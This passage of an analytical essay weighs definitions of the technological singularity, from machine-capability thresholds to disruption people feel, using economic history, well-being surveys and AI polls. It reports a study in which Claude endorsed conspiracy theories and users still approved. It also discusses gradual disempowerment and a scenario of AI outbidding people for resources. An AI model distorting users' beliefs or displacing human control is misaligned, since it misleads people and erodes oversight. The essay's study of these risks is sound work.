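Hutter supports his claim about outsiders with a result from information theory. An efficient society has good reasons to compress its data, and perfectly compressed data look exactly like random noise. Outsiders might measure the heat from the computers and study it as a curious physical phenomenon.

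In *The Singularity*, a reply to his commentators, the philosopher David Chalmers was somewhat more inclined to think that people would notice. He argued that even an explosion inside a fixed set of computers would probably affect the world outside. Insiders would probably have some unaccelerated process to compare themselves with, and improved algorithms would change what they could think as well as how fast. He conceded that insiders might miss a perfectly uniform speed-up and that outsiders would probably not see the whole process. He therefore disputes how likely Hutter's conditions are, and he is probably right that a perfectly uniform speed-up would be rare. Hutter calls his own scenarios caricatures and expects a real virtual world to mix faster and slower minds, but he still maintains that an explosion might go unobserved.

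A better argument that nothing has exploded comes from Hutter's distinction between speed and intelligence. If two programs always give the same answers and one is faster, it isn't obvious that the faster one is more intelligent. When a whole world speeds up together, everything inside it keeps the same relative speed, and only the comparison with clocks outside changes. On this view, the story contains a speed explosion but no intelligence explosion, whether or not anyone is watching.

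An example from Chalmers weighs against this. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and he places it many levels beyond people, even if speed is its only advantage. But the being is so impressive because the world around it has not sped up. Among equally fast rivals, and facing problems that arose just as fast, it would be an ordinary competent engineer. Whether a speed explosion counts as an intelligence explosion therefore depends on whose clock one uses, and an outsider has good reason to use their own.

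Hutter also proposes a standard that does not depend on witnesses, in effect a measure of capability. He would define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and give every agent a score between 0 and 1 that could rise with nobody watching. The score could never become infinite, but Hutter notes that a tiny lead near the top might decide which agents survive.

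The argument is also less damaging to a definition based on felt disruption than it first appears, because people who can't recognize an intelligence explosion can still notice that something is transforming their surroundings. Hutter expects outsiders to see a massive rearrangement of matter that they can't understand. If the insiders take over more and more matter for their computers, he expects the outsiders to compete for resources, then try to flee, and finally die or become part of the virtual world. They would report an upheaval for as long as they could, but afterwards nobody would be left to survey. A requirement that the disruption last several years might therefore never be met in the worst case. The definition needs an exception for upheavals that kill the people reporting them.

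### Disruption before the event

People can also experience an upheaval before machines reach any threshold, because they act on what they expect. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) uses "social singularity" to mean a break in society caused by the expected approach of a technological threshold. Von Neumann's remark and many later accounts treat the technical and social breaks together, but Jedlička separates them and argues that the social break could come first.

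He developed the idea in reply to scenarios of "gradual disempowerment", in which AI takes over economic, cultural and political functions until people have no real influence. He finds it implausible that the people in these scenarios barely resist. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička admits that such revolts often had only a brief effect, but he thinks the workers AI threatens, many of them highly skilled, may be better placed to organize.

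A social singularity could prevent the technical event. People come to believe that the threshold is near and work out what it would mean for them. Those who depend on AI for their income defend it, while those who expect to lose their jobs or their autonomy organize against it. If the opponents win enough power, governments or companies restrict the research, and no machine crosses the threshold because people acted on the prediction that one soon would.

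Jedlička does not claim that events must go this way. Expectation can also speed up development. Governments might crush the opposition and so entrench AI for decades, or everyone might ignore the warnings until the machines cross the threshold.

For Jedlička, a social singularity begins only when the response to the expected threshold is powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI. Protest, backlash and delay are not enough. This differs from felt disruption. A few governments could meet his condition by halting AI research by treaty, yet a survey would miss it if most of their citizens hardly noticed. A survey could also find widespread dread that did not meet the condition because it altered no decision about AI.

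The weak point is that Jedlička gives no measure of when a response has become powerful enough, and he acknowledges that his framework is not a complete predictive model. Successful prevention would also be hard to confirm. If no machine ever crossed the threshold, some people would credit the resistance and others would say that nobody could have built such a machine anyway.

### Fitting a date to the excitement

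Six months before Jedlička's paper, Cam Pedersen, in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, had made a half-joking attempt to calculate a date. He collected five series of data:

- scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test for language models
- the amount of text that a dollar buys from a model
- the time between major model releases
- the share of code that the AI assistant Copilot writes
- the number of research papers in the past 12 months on "emergent" behaviour, meaning abilities that appear unexpectedly in AI systems

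He fitted each one with a hyperbola:

x(t) = k/(t_s − t) + c

The curve becomes infinite at the date t_s, while k and c set its scale and starting level. When Pedersen looked for one date to fit all five series, the best was always the latest he had let the program try. A hyperbola that becomes infinite in the distant future is almost a straight line today, and straight lines fit noisy data quite well. He therefore took each series separately and looked for a date that fitted better than both earlier and later ones. Only the count of papers had such a date, a Tuesday in 2034. Pedersen concluded that the machines were improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them was accelerating.

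Pedersen pointed out several of the weaknesses himself. MMLU scores can't rise above 100%, so they will never follow a hyperbola. The Copilot series has only two points, and a curve with two adjustable constants can pass through both exactly for any chosen date. The count of papers alone determines the date, and without it the date again moves to the limit of the search. After a reader found errors in three of the test scores, he corrected them, and the date stayed the same to the millisecond.

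His contrast between steadily improving machines and excited humans has another problem, because he took logarithms of the cost series before fitting a line to it. The straight line therefore represents exponential growth, which means that text from AI models was getting cheaper at an accelerating pace in absolute terms. Of his other series, one is a capped score and another has only two points, so only the release intervals suggest that the machines were improving steadily.

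The number of papers is not a good measure of felt disruption either. It can rise because the field is hiring or because "emergent" has become a fashionable word. Papers reflect what researchers find interesting, which may have little to do with how a bus driver's life has changed. And a finite number of researchers can write only so many papers, so the count will eventually have to stop following the curve, as world population did.

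Pedersen also wrote of a "social singularity", roughly the point where people can no longer make coherent collective decisions about machines. His most useful evidence of disruption arriving before the technology does is about lay-offs. Employers announced 1.1 million of them in 2025 and explicitly cited AI for more than 55,000, or about 5%. He also cites a finding that companies were cutting jobs because of what they expected AI to do, not what it was already doing.

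Employers may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, so the 55,000 figure could be too high. Jedlička thinks the true cause matters less for politics than it seems, because people will direct their anger at whatever they believe caused their job loss. It matters more for felt disruption, because the upheaval is supposed to come from technology.

### When the alarm is false

If an expectation can bring about a singularity, a false alarm might count as one. A rumour that a company is months away from superintelligence could lead employers to freeze hiring, students to abandon their degrees and savers to sell their shares. If the company admitted three years later that its method had never worked, many people would find it absurd to say that the singularity had happened.

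Jedlička's reply would probably start from a bank run, an example he takes from the sociologist Robert Merton. Customers of a sound bank hear that it is about to fail, so they all withdraw their money. The bank then fails, even though the belief was false when they acted on it. In the same way, the students in the invented case really did lose their degrees, and a definition meant to record upheaval in people's lives should include them.

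But the comparison fails because a run on a bank makes the rumour true, whereas fear of superintelligence does not create one. If the fear stops the research, it makes the rumour false. The panic is real, but it is a different event from the one people feared. Calling both events "the singularity" would let a company set off a panic with a bold forecast and then cite the panic as proof that the forecast was right. Jedlička's separate term avoids this, as long as nobody treats a social singularity as evidence about machines.

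The four settings would exclude most false alarms. A month of panic is too short, and a scare confined to the stock market may affect too few people. But a false alarm that froze hiring for three years could meet all four. A stricter definition could count only upheaval caused by what technology does, not by what people believe it is about to do. That would rule out the hiring freeze, but it would also leave out job losses among workers who were let go two years before the system that replaced them arrived and did the work well.

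While the alarm lasts, a survey can't tell these cases apart, because a student who leaves university over a false rumour gives the same answers as one who leaves over a true one. The difference may be unclear even afterwards. If protesters had forced the company to stop before it discovered that its method didn't work, nobody could have disproved a claim that they had prevented the singularity.

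## Evidence on how people experience rapid change

Technology transformed Britain between 1760 and 1900, so the period can be used to check whether people who live through a transformation report an upheaval. Nobody ran opinion surveys then, but economic historians have reconstructed wages and output, and several hundred working people wrote their life stories.

### Wages during the Industrial Revolution

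Friedrich Engels complained in 1845 that factory owners were growing rich while their workers stayed poor. *Engels’ pause* (Allen, 2009) found that he was largely right. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46%, but the real wage, meaning what a wage would buy, rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%, so workers did eventually share in the growth.

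| Period | Growth in output per worker, per year | Growth in real wage, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Allen attributes the pause to the demand for capital. New technology made machines and buildings more profitable. Between the late 18th century and the middle of the 19th, the profit rate rose from about 10% to over 20%, and capital's share of national income rose from 20% to over 40%. Owners saved and invested part of these profits. Once they had built up the capital that the technology required, wages began to rise along with output.

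Other historians put more weight on bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. The economist Gregory Clark doubts there was a pause at all, because he thinks wages grew faster and output more slowly than these figures show. Allen finds Clark's estimates unconvincing, but Allen's own account also depends on reconstructed wages and prices.

If Allen is right, the average worker's pay did not rise during the thirty years in which the famous inventions came into use. Even in the fastest period, output per worker grew by little more than 1% a year, far below the 20% that Nordhaus set as the threshold for an economic singularity. A worker who compared each year's pay with the last would have had little reason to report a break in history.

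### What working people wrote

Wages measure only part of people's lives, and averages hide what happened to those who moved or changed trades. In *Working class autobiography in the industrial revolution* (2013), Emma Griffin drew on nearly 400 autobiographies by working people and found them much more positive than most historians had been. The writers recalled that work in the countryside was irregular, and that even blacksmiths and shoemakers struggled because their neighbours could not pay them. Industry brought steady work, much of it outside the factories, in mining, building and transport. In a city, a man could also attend night school, choose his own church, join a union, or get drunk without his employer seeing him.

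One of these writers was John Lincoln, born in 1777, whose story Griffin (2022) tells in *Writing about Life Writing*. He left farm and household work in Norfolk for the Royal Arsenal at Woolwich, where he found "the work was very Light and the pay very good" and at one point earned 38 shillings a week. After the peace with France in 1814, the arsenal laid him off. He eventually returned to Norfolk, where he worked as a day labourer and received a small allowance from the parish. Yet about halfway through his memoir he turns to his religious conversion, and most of the rest is about his faith and how he came to preach in his own cottage.

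Lincoln gained and lost a good industrial job within a few years, but he treated neither event as the turning point of his life. If a pollster had asked him how far machines had changed his life, he might have reported a large change, because the question would have made him think of machines. When he chose his own subject, he made his faith the point of the story. He also compared places, Norfolk and Woolwich, rather than decades. Griffin finds the same in other memoirs, which often compare industrial work with the farm labour the writers had left.

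The economic historian Jane Humphries doubts that these writers represent their class. In *Through the Mill*, her review of Griffin's book *Liberty's Dawn*, she accepts that they came from typical families but points out that they were unusual in having the skill and desire to tell their own stories. Several gave their books titles such as *Climbing the Ladder* and *How I Got On*. Of the 350 people in Griffin's sample, only 12 who were born in rural areas remained agricultural workers, far fewer than one would expect from the censuses.

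Humphries also asks why, if fathers were earning more, families sent their children to work at ever younger ages. She thinks that deregulation pushed down men's wages and devalued trades such as tailoring and shoemaking, so households needed what the children could earn. This would help reconcile the memoirs with Allen's figures. Men who moved into better-paid jobs could have gained a good deal while the average stayed flat, if other men's skills were losing value. The men who lost out would also have been less likely to write memoirs.

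Women are almost absent from the memoirs of the period, so Griffin turned to nearly 700 autobiographies by people born between 1830 and 1903, about a third of them women. Among the almost 500 writers whose fathers had neither died nor deserted the family, fewer than half gave clear evidence that their father worked steadily and shared all his earnings. Many of the fathers spent the money on drink, and others on gambling, clubs or politics. Molly Murphy, born in Lancashire in 1890, grew up with the consequences after her father, a factory foreman, led a failed strike and resigned on principle. He had enjoyed the higher pay and independence that Griffin's earlier male writers praised, and she thought his resignation was "just silly".

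The father and daughter lived through the same events in the same household, but they would have given a pollster very different answers. A survey of only the wage earner would have recorded a gain.

### Whether the singularity has already happened

Cosma Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, argued that the singularity was the Industrial Revolution and that it was over by the end of 1918. He found each of the usual signs of a singularity in that period. Technology grew exponentially, and every attempt at long-range prediction failed. Human life changed in profoundly disorienting ways, distance constrained people less, and they embraced the fusion of humans with machines. Vast inhuman systems for processing information also appeared and kept expanding. These were markets and bureaucracies, which he described as endlessly calculating but not intelligent in the way people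 are.

Shalizi called his idea that the singularity happened in the 19th century a "semi-crank pet notion" and offered no measurements, but it is a good test of a definition. If the singularity means human affairs changing beyond recognition, as it did for von Neumann, it is hard to explain why the 19th century shouldn't qualify. The economist Brad DeLong, who reprinted Shalizi's piece, observes that even in the oldest professions, working life today would be almost unrecognizable to our ancestors. To exclude the period, a definition would need a further requirement about thinking machines or speed.

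It is less clear that the period qualifies as a felt disruption. DeLong compares eras, as Urban does with his visitor from 1750, and the transformation took longer than a lifetime. People at the time did notice a large change. By the mid-19th century, novelists, poets and economists were arguing about the "Condition of England", and many of them described the change as a loss. The working men in Griffin's archive saw much the same changes and often described a gain. These accounts don't agree on whether the change was an ordeal, and nobody asked a representative group of people how much their own lives had altered.

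### Which shocks fade

Researchers can ask the same people the same question over many years to test Altman's claim that life feels normal because people get used to each advance. Many psychologists once thought that people get used to almost anything and return to a personal "set point" of happiness. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* recounts how studies in the 2000s overturned this view by showing that some changes in happiness last.

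Unemployment is the most relevant case. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Andrew Clark, Ed Diener and colleagues, 2008) used an annual West German survey from 1984 to 2003, with more than 130,000 yearly answers from people aged 16 to 60. Interviewers asked, "How satisfied are you with your life, all things considered?" on a scale from 0 to 10. During those years, 1,087 men and 1,019 women in the sample became unemployed.

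To see whether people adapted, the researchers fitted this equation:

LS = a + bX + θ₀U₀ + θ₁U₁ + … + θ₅U₅ + error

LS is a person's life satisfaction in a given year, and a is that person's own usual level, so the equation compares people with themselves. X stands for other influences, including income, health and marriage. U₀ is 1 if the person has been unemployed for less than a year and 0 otherwise, U₁ is the same indicator for one to two years, and so on up to U₅ for five years or more. Each θ is the effect of unemployment at that stage. If people got used to being out of work, the later θs would shrink towards zero.

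| Time unemployed | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | −0.76 | −0.53 |
| 1–2 years | −0.78 | −0.34 |
| 2–3 years | −0.59 | −0.34 |
| 3–4 years | −0.67 | −0.49 |
| 4–5 years | −0.85 | −0.34 |
| 5 years or more | −0.52 | −0.15 |

The men's figures show little sign of adaptation. The estimate for five years or more is smaller than the first, but it has a wide margin of error. The last two figures for women are not statistically different from zero, but they are based on very few people. All the figures compare unemployment with being outside the labour force. Men with jobs scored 0.23 points above that group, so moving from work into unemployment lowered a man's score by about one point. A major health problem lowered scores by 0.82 points.

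People did adapt to the other five events in the study, which were marriage, divorce, the death of a spouse, the birth of a child and being laid off. Widowhood caused the sharpest initial fall in satisfaction, but most of it had gone after two years. The layoff result is surprising because layoffs often lead to unemployment, which people did not get used to. Being laid off lowered satisfaction in the year it happened and the year before, but had no lasting effect once the researchers had accounted for income and whether the person was working.

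If AI destroyed many jobs and the workers soon found others, annual surveys of life satisfaction might show only a brief dip. If the workers stayed unemployed, the dip should persist. But finding a job may not repair all the damage. In *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction*, Lucas and colleagues (2004) followed more than 24,000 people in Germany for 15 years and found that, on average, people who lost work did not fully regain their earlier satisfaction even after finding new jobs.

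Clark, Georgellis and Sanfey (1999) found in *Scarring* that past unemployment lowers well-being but also reduces the effect of being unemployed now. A second wave of job losses might therefore appear milder than the first, even if it harmed people just as much. All three studies used the same German panel, so their agreement that unemployment does lasting harm is weaker evidence than agreement across three countries would be.

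Two other papers offer some supporting evidence. *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?* quotes a review by Diener and colleagues, who concluded that people adapt completely to marriage but that many never fully adapt to unemployment or severe disability. *Repeated Bereavement Takes Its Toll on Subjective Well-Being* cites a meta-analysis that found sustained declines in well-being after unemployment, divorce and the loss of a spouse. The studies mostly agree that the effects of unemployment last, but the meta-analysis contradicts Clark, Diener and colleagues on divorce and the loss of a spouse, so it is not settled which shocks fade.

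The effect of job loss can look large or small depending on the statistic. *Do stressful life events impact long-term well-being?* compared people who had lost a job with similar people who had not. The job losers were less satisfied, and the gap did not change significantly from 2018 to 2019, but job loss accounted for only about 1% of the variation in satisfaction. The effect on each person who loses a job could still be large, because people's satisfaction differs for many other reasons. But this does mean that a national average would barely change. If 5% of adults became unemployed and each lost one point on a scale of 10, the average would fall by 0.05 points.

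A survey about how people felt yesterday could also miss an upheaval that a survey about life as a whole would pick up. In *The Impact of Unemployment on Cognitive, Affective and Eudaimonic Well-Being Facets*, Lawes and colleagues found that becoming unemployed had no immediate effect on people's moods or sense of meaning, though some did become less satisfied with their lives.

Life satisfaction is also an imperfect measure of how disrupted people feel. A widow whose satisfaction has recovered after two years still lives a very different life, and would probably say so. Satisfaction can also rise during an upheaval, as it does when people marry. The studies show that people often stop feeling bad about a change, but they don't show that people stop noticing it, so they support only part of Altman's explanation.

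They also concern events that strike one person at a time while friends and neighbours carry on as before. A technology that changed everyone's work at once might be easier to bear, because nobody would fall behind their neighbours, or harder, because there would be fewer jobs to move to.

### An upheaval with another cause

In the spring of 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic changed daily life for almost everyone within weeks. Gallup asks Americans to rate their present life and the life they expect in five years from 0 to 10, and counts them as "thriving" if they rate the present at 7 or higher and the future at 8 or higher. In April 2020 the share who were thriving fell to 46.4%, matching the low from November 2008, during the financial crisis.

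A virus and a banking collapse thus produced the same number. From the two readings alone, no one could have told which was which, or ruled out a new technology as the cause of either. In June 2021, with vaccines widely available, the share reached 59.2%, then the highest on record. Part of that rise probably reflects hope, because the measure combines how people think their lives are going with how they expect them to go.

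Asking people what caused the changes in their lives would help, but their answers could still mislead. In 2020 millions of people began to work, study and see their relatives through a screen. Many could truthfully have told a pollster that technology had transformed their lives that year, but most of the software was already available in 2019, and they used it more because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Similarly, if employers adopt AI during a recession, workers could blame AI for job cuts caused by weak sales, or blame weak sales for job cuts caused by AI.

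### What people say about AI

Surveys about AI can separate what people have experienced from what they expect. In October 2024 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, asked 5,273 employed adults about both. Of these, 16% said that at least some of their work was done with AI, while 52% said they were worried about how AI might be used in the workplace in future, and 32% thought it would lead to fewer job opportunities for them in the long run. At least two-thirds of the worried workers therefore did not yet do any of their work with AI.

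Estimates of AI use depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the second quarter of 2025, 40% of US employees told Gallup they used AI in their job at least a few times a year, but only 8% used it every day. Outside work, Pew found in early 2025 that 34% of US adults had ever used ChatGPT, about twice the share in 2023, but that includes people who tried it only once. None of these figures measures how much AI had changed people's lives. A person can also be affected by AI without using it, such as an illustrator whose clients switch to generated pictures.

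For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts many of the same questions between August and October 2024. It found the experts among authors and speakers at AI conferences.

| Answer | Public | Experts | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% | Expectation |
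| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% | 39% | Expectation |
| More concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life | 51% | 15% | Present feeling |
| Contact with AI several times a day or more | 27%, about themselves | 79%, about people in the US | Experience |

The experts were much more hopeful than the public, as one would expect of people who had chosen to work on AI and whose careers were benefiting from it. Their answers are a poor guide to how the change feels to a payroll clerk. The public's answers are little evidence of how close the machines are to any capability threshold, because few of the people asked had a way of knowing.

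Pew repeated the question about concern and excitement in June 2025, when 50% of 5,023 adults were more concerned than excited and 10% were more excited. The share who were more concerned had risen substantially from 37% in 2021, but most of the rise had happened by 2023, and concern was flat between the last two surveys while the models improved a great deal. The question also measures feelings about AI in general, so someone could be deeply concerned even if their own year had been ordinary.

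These surveys predate the events of 2026, so they can't show whether the break-in at Hugging Face or the companies' announcements changed anyone's mind. They also cover all adults or all workers, so a change confined to young people in occupations exposed to AI would barely show in the results.

The last row of Pew's table raises a harder problem, which is that some people are in contact with AI without recognizing it. Experts may overestimate how often other people come across AI, but they also know that it filters spam, recommends videos and flags suspicious card payments, which most users never think about. People can also miss its larger effects. A graduate who sends out eighty applications and hears nothing may be competing with software for the work, may have been rejected by software, or may be looking in a bad year. She can report that having no job has disrupted her life, but she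 has no way of knowing which of these is the reason.

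## Arguments for and against each definition

People often can't tell what has disrupted their lives, which is a reason to define the singularity by machine capability. But machines can improve enormously without affecting anyone, which favors defining it by disruption. Both definitions have serious arguments behind them, and numbering the premises of each argument makes its weak steps easier to find.

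### The case for capability

1. Machines cause the upheaval.
2. Observers can detect a cause before its effects.
3. A definition should mark a time when action still helps.
4. Therefore, a capability threshold should define the singularity.

Machines are only part of what causes upheaval in ordinary lives. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to go through. The printing press made it possible to spread the ideas of the Reformation widely, but it did so by serving religious and political quarrels that people were already having. Upheaval can even come before the capable machines, as when employers stop hiring because of what they expect AI to do. A definition based on a capability threshold will therefore include some cases where no upheaval follows and miss some real upheavals.

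Whether observers can detect the cause before its effects depends on which capability they watch and how much companies let them see. METR confirmed Anthropic's speed-up about a year after it began, but before any effect on economic growth was visible. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported the employment gap among young workers in August 2025, before the speed-up started. If AI caused that gap, it did so without crossing a threshold for the rate of progress.

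The third premise assumes that a definition's purpose is to give warning, which matters to a government but not to a historian. It also doesn't support every capability threshold. If a threshold set at superintelligence comes too late, as Wood's view implies, AI's share of research work would be a better one. A useful threshold has to come before the upheaval and be closely connected to it. Spending on data centres rises before the models improve, but few people would call that spending the singularity.

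Machine capability may be only loosely connected to disruption in ordinary lives. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that society changes only as fast as people adopt new tools, decades could pass between a capability and its effects. The effects might never come if customers found no use for the capability or governments banned it. Defenders of the capability definition can reply that some effects, such as a loss of control or the break-in at Hugging Face, don't depend on adoption.

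The reply holds for attacks and loss of control but not for jobs and incomes, which depend on adoption. It therefore supports a threshold for specific dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, much better than it supports a general score. Someone who mainly fears unemployment would learn more from payroll records than from either measure.

### The case for experience

1. The word originally referred to a break in human affairs.
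2. An event among machines that touches nobody is not a break in human affairs.
3. The people affected have the standing to say what counts as a break.
4. Therefore, felt disruption should define the singularity.

The first premise is true of von Neumann's remark, as Ulam recalled it, but a word's origin doesn't fix its meaning. "Atom" comes from a Greek word for "uncuttable", and physicists kept using it after splitting the atom. The premise shows only that a definition based on human affairs has good historical support.

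The second premise is hard to deny, but an event can touch people without their noticing. For example, a bank's software might turn down a borrower who assumes a clerk made the decision. The argument needs the third premise to get from "touches nobody" to "nobody reports it".

People are entitled to say how much a change matters to them, and no engineer can overrule a laid-off clerk on that. But they may be wrong about how much control they still have over their own decisions, just as a patient who knows best how much a pain hurts often misjudges its cause.

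Some evidence of this comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an automated study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average.

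A thumbs-up on one conversation is weak evidence of how someone will feel about it later. Some users sent messages Claude had written for them and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others acted on conspiracy theories Claude had endorsed, and most of them still believed the theories when the conversation ended. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because the researchers could not see what happened in users' lives. But people sometimes approved of exchanges that could weaken their judgement, so approval alone can't establish that they are still in control.

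### Losing influence in comfort

The same thing could happen to a whole society. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their civilization with no sudden jump in AI capability and no plot by AI systems to seize power. Douglas and another of the authors, David Duvenaud, also worked on the Claude study, so the two papers are not fully independent. The argument has six premises:

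1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on their side through deliberate acts, such as voting and shopping, and also because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. The systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
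5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If all of them drift away from human interests, people will be unable to command resources or influence events.

In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich. Suppose that people direct 90% of an economy's output, and that over some decades output grows twentyfold while their share falls to 10%. They then have more than twice as much as before, but the share they direct is a ninth of what it was. A survey of living standards would show a large improvement. In the harsher outcome, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

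A definition based on disruption in ordinary lives would cover the harsher outcome, but perhaps only near the end. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do everything. Workers who compared each year's pay with the last would see no loss for most of that time.

Critics have challenged most of the premises. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions whether today's institutions serve people as well as the first premise assumes. If the paper is right, people have less influence to lose but also weaker means of correcting the drift.

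The second premise has better support. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes tend to be less responsive to their citizens, who have less to bargain with. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that labour has received around 60% of US output for over a century, although Nordhaus found capital's share rising since 2000. But people still rule the oil states, so their example shows how most citizens could lose influence, not how everyone could.

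*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough but detailed notes, makes a similar objection to the third premise. Even if nobody earned wages, some people would still own the companies, computers and land. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to these owners, and if the systems earned something, governments could tax it. Power would then be concentrated among a few people. The critic guesses that all humans losing power while AI systems do what their owners want is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that does not obey.

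Ownership may protect people less than this suggests. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocrats began the Industrial Revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's (2025) forum post *Gradual Disempowerment*, uses the same history to ask whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be good, since few people now regret the aristocracy's decline. The critic of the third premise also thinks refusing to let well-behaved AI make decisions could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, so their decline doesn't show whether losing power to machines would be equally harmless.

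Another dispute is whether people could coordinate to stop the process. The critic thinks they could, because only a few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies, and truthful AI could warn them. One of the paper's authors replied in a discussion of *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might fail to solve such problems. For example, he says, brilliant AI diplomats for neighbouring states in an arms race might negotiate an end to it, or they might race to make threats they can't take back. He is unsure which would happen and considers this the main factual question in the dispute.

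The critic adds that a slow problem leaves time to respond as it emerges, and Jedlička objects that the scenario omits resistance, such as the strikes in which screenwriters demanded rules on AI. Both replies depend on people noticing the problem, so they are convincing if people lose their jobs to AI but much less so if people become richer every year.

The argument counts against defining the singularity by felt disruption even without its most disputed conclusion. If most people could lose their influence while living comfortably, a break in human affairs could occur without anyone reporting it, even if a few owners stayed in charge. The critics largely accept that this could happen. Whether it would be permanent is harder to say. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people also have no realistic means of recovering their influence, which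 a survey of present feelings could not establish.

Gradual disempowerment is also a problem for capability thresholds, because it can happen without a sudden jump in what machines can do. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's influence directly, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions it makes and the amount of money it spends unsupervised. They admit that researchers do not yet know how to distinguish AI that helps people decide from AI that displaces them.

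### Two test cases

Two invented cases separate the definitions.

In the first case, an AI as good as a human researcher takes over its own development inside a sealed laboratory. On a fixed set of chips, its power doubles ten times in a year, each doubling faster than the last, which makes it about a thousand times as powerful. The staff then switch it off. Nobody outside ever uses it or hears about it.

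In the second case, a society changes so much over sixty years that a visitor from the first year would recognize almost nothing. Machines take over most jobs, and families, schools and governments change too. People design all the machines, which improve at a steady pace. The economy grows by 4% a year, as it did before, and ends up about ten times as large. Nobody reports a shock in any single year.

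| Definition | Sealed laboratory | Sixty quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-time singularity | No, growth stops at a finite level | No |
| Capability: level | Yes | Yes, for most jobs |
| Capability: participation | Yes | No |
| Capability: rate | Only if one year is long enough | No |
| Capability: strength | Yes, until the staff stop it | No |
| Economic singularity | No | No |
| Felt disruption since last year | No | No |
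| Felt disruption over sixty years | No | Yes, among the old |
| Social singularity | No | No |
| Permanent loss of influence | No | Depends on who makes the decisions |

If a laboratory built an AI that reached the capability threshold, then switched it off before it changed anyone's life, it would seem odd to say that the singularity had happened. Yet a government that found out would have an urgent reason to act, because the staff could switch the AI back on. Most of that reason would disappear if the staff had destroyed every copy and every record of how it worked. This suggests that capability matters because of what it makes possible, and that reaching a threshold is better understood as a warning than as the singularity itself.

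The quiet society is a problem for supporters of felt disruption. It fits von Neumann's phrase about human affairs better than the laboratory does, but a survey that compares each year with the last would never detect it. Supporters could use a sixty-year baseline instead, but the result would come far too late for anyone to act on. Or they could deny that such slow change is a break, and Eden's requirement of a discontinuity supports this. But then a complete change in human life would not be enough for a singularity, and they could no longer rely on von Neumann's phrase alone.

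### Whether the dispute is only about a word

The philosopher William James described a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. James said that whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. The man does go round it in the sense of passing to its north, east, south and west, but not in the sense of passing behind it, and people who make this distinction have nothing left to argue about.

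Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what a word means. His test has three steps:

1. Ban the word.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the two sides still disagree about, and that forms part of the original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is not wholly verbal. If there isn't, it almost certainly is.

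He allows an exception for words so basic that no others can express the disagreement. If people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet stop saying "planet", it is hard to find anything left to disagree about. People arguing about whether a suspect is a murderer can drop the word and still disagree about whether the suspect used the knife.

Two people could agree that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in 2026, that people still took part in all the research, and that economic growth stayed normal, yet disagree about whether the singularity has begun. If they stop using the word, they may find that they agree about everything that has happened. That part of the dispute is verbal, and it probably accounts for much of the disagreement between chief executives and their critics. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, notes that the right response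 to a merely verbal dispute seems to be to declare it over.

Chalmers suggests replacing a disputed word with two new ones to see what disagreement remains. Here, S1 can stand for crossing a capability threshold and S2 for disruption that people feel in their lives. Two people who define the singularity differently may still disagree about the facts, namely whether S1 leads to S2 and whether that takes two years or forty. If S1 reliably comes first, it is worth monitoring even for someone who cares only about S2.

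Two people could also agree on every fact about AI and still value influence differently, so more data on AI won't resolve their disagreement. One may think that a comfortable population without influence has lost something terrible, while the other may see no harm if everyone is content.

Even if they settle both questions, they may still disagree about when to act. Acting at S1 risks disrupting useful research over a false alarm, and waiting for S2 risks acting too late. Someone who thinks a loss of control would be irreversible will accept many more false alarms than someone who expects mistakes to be fixable.

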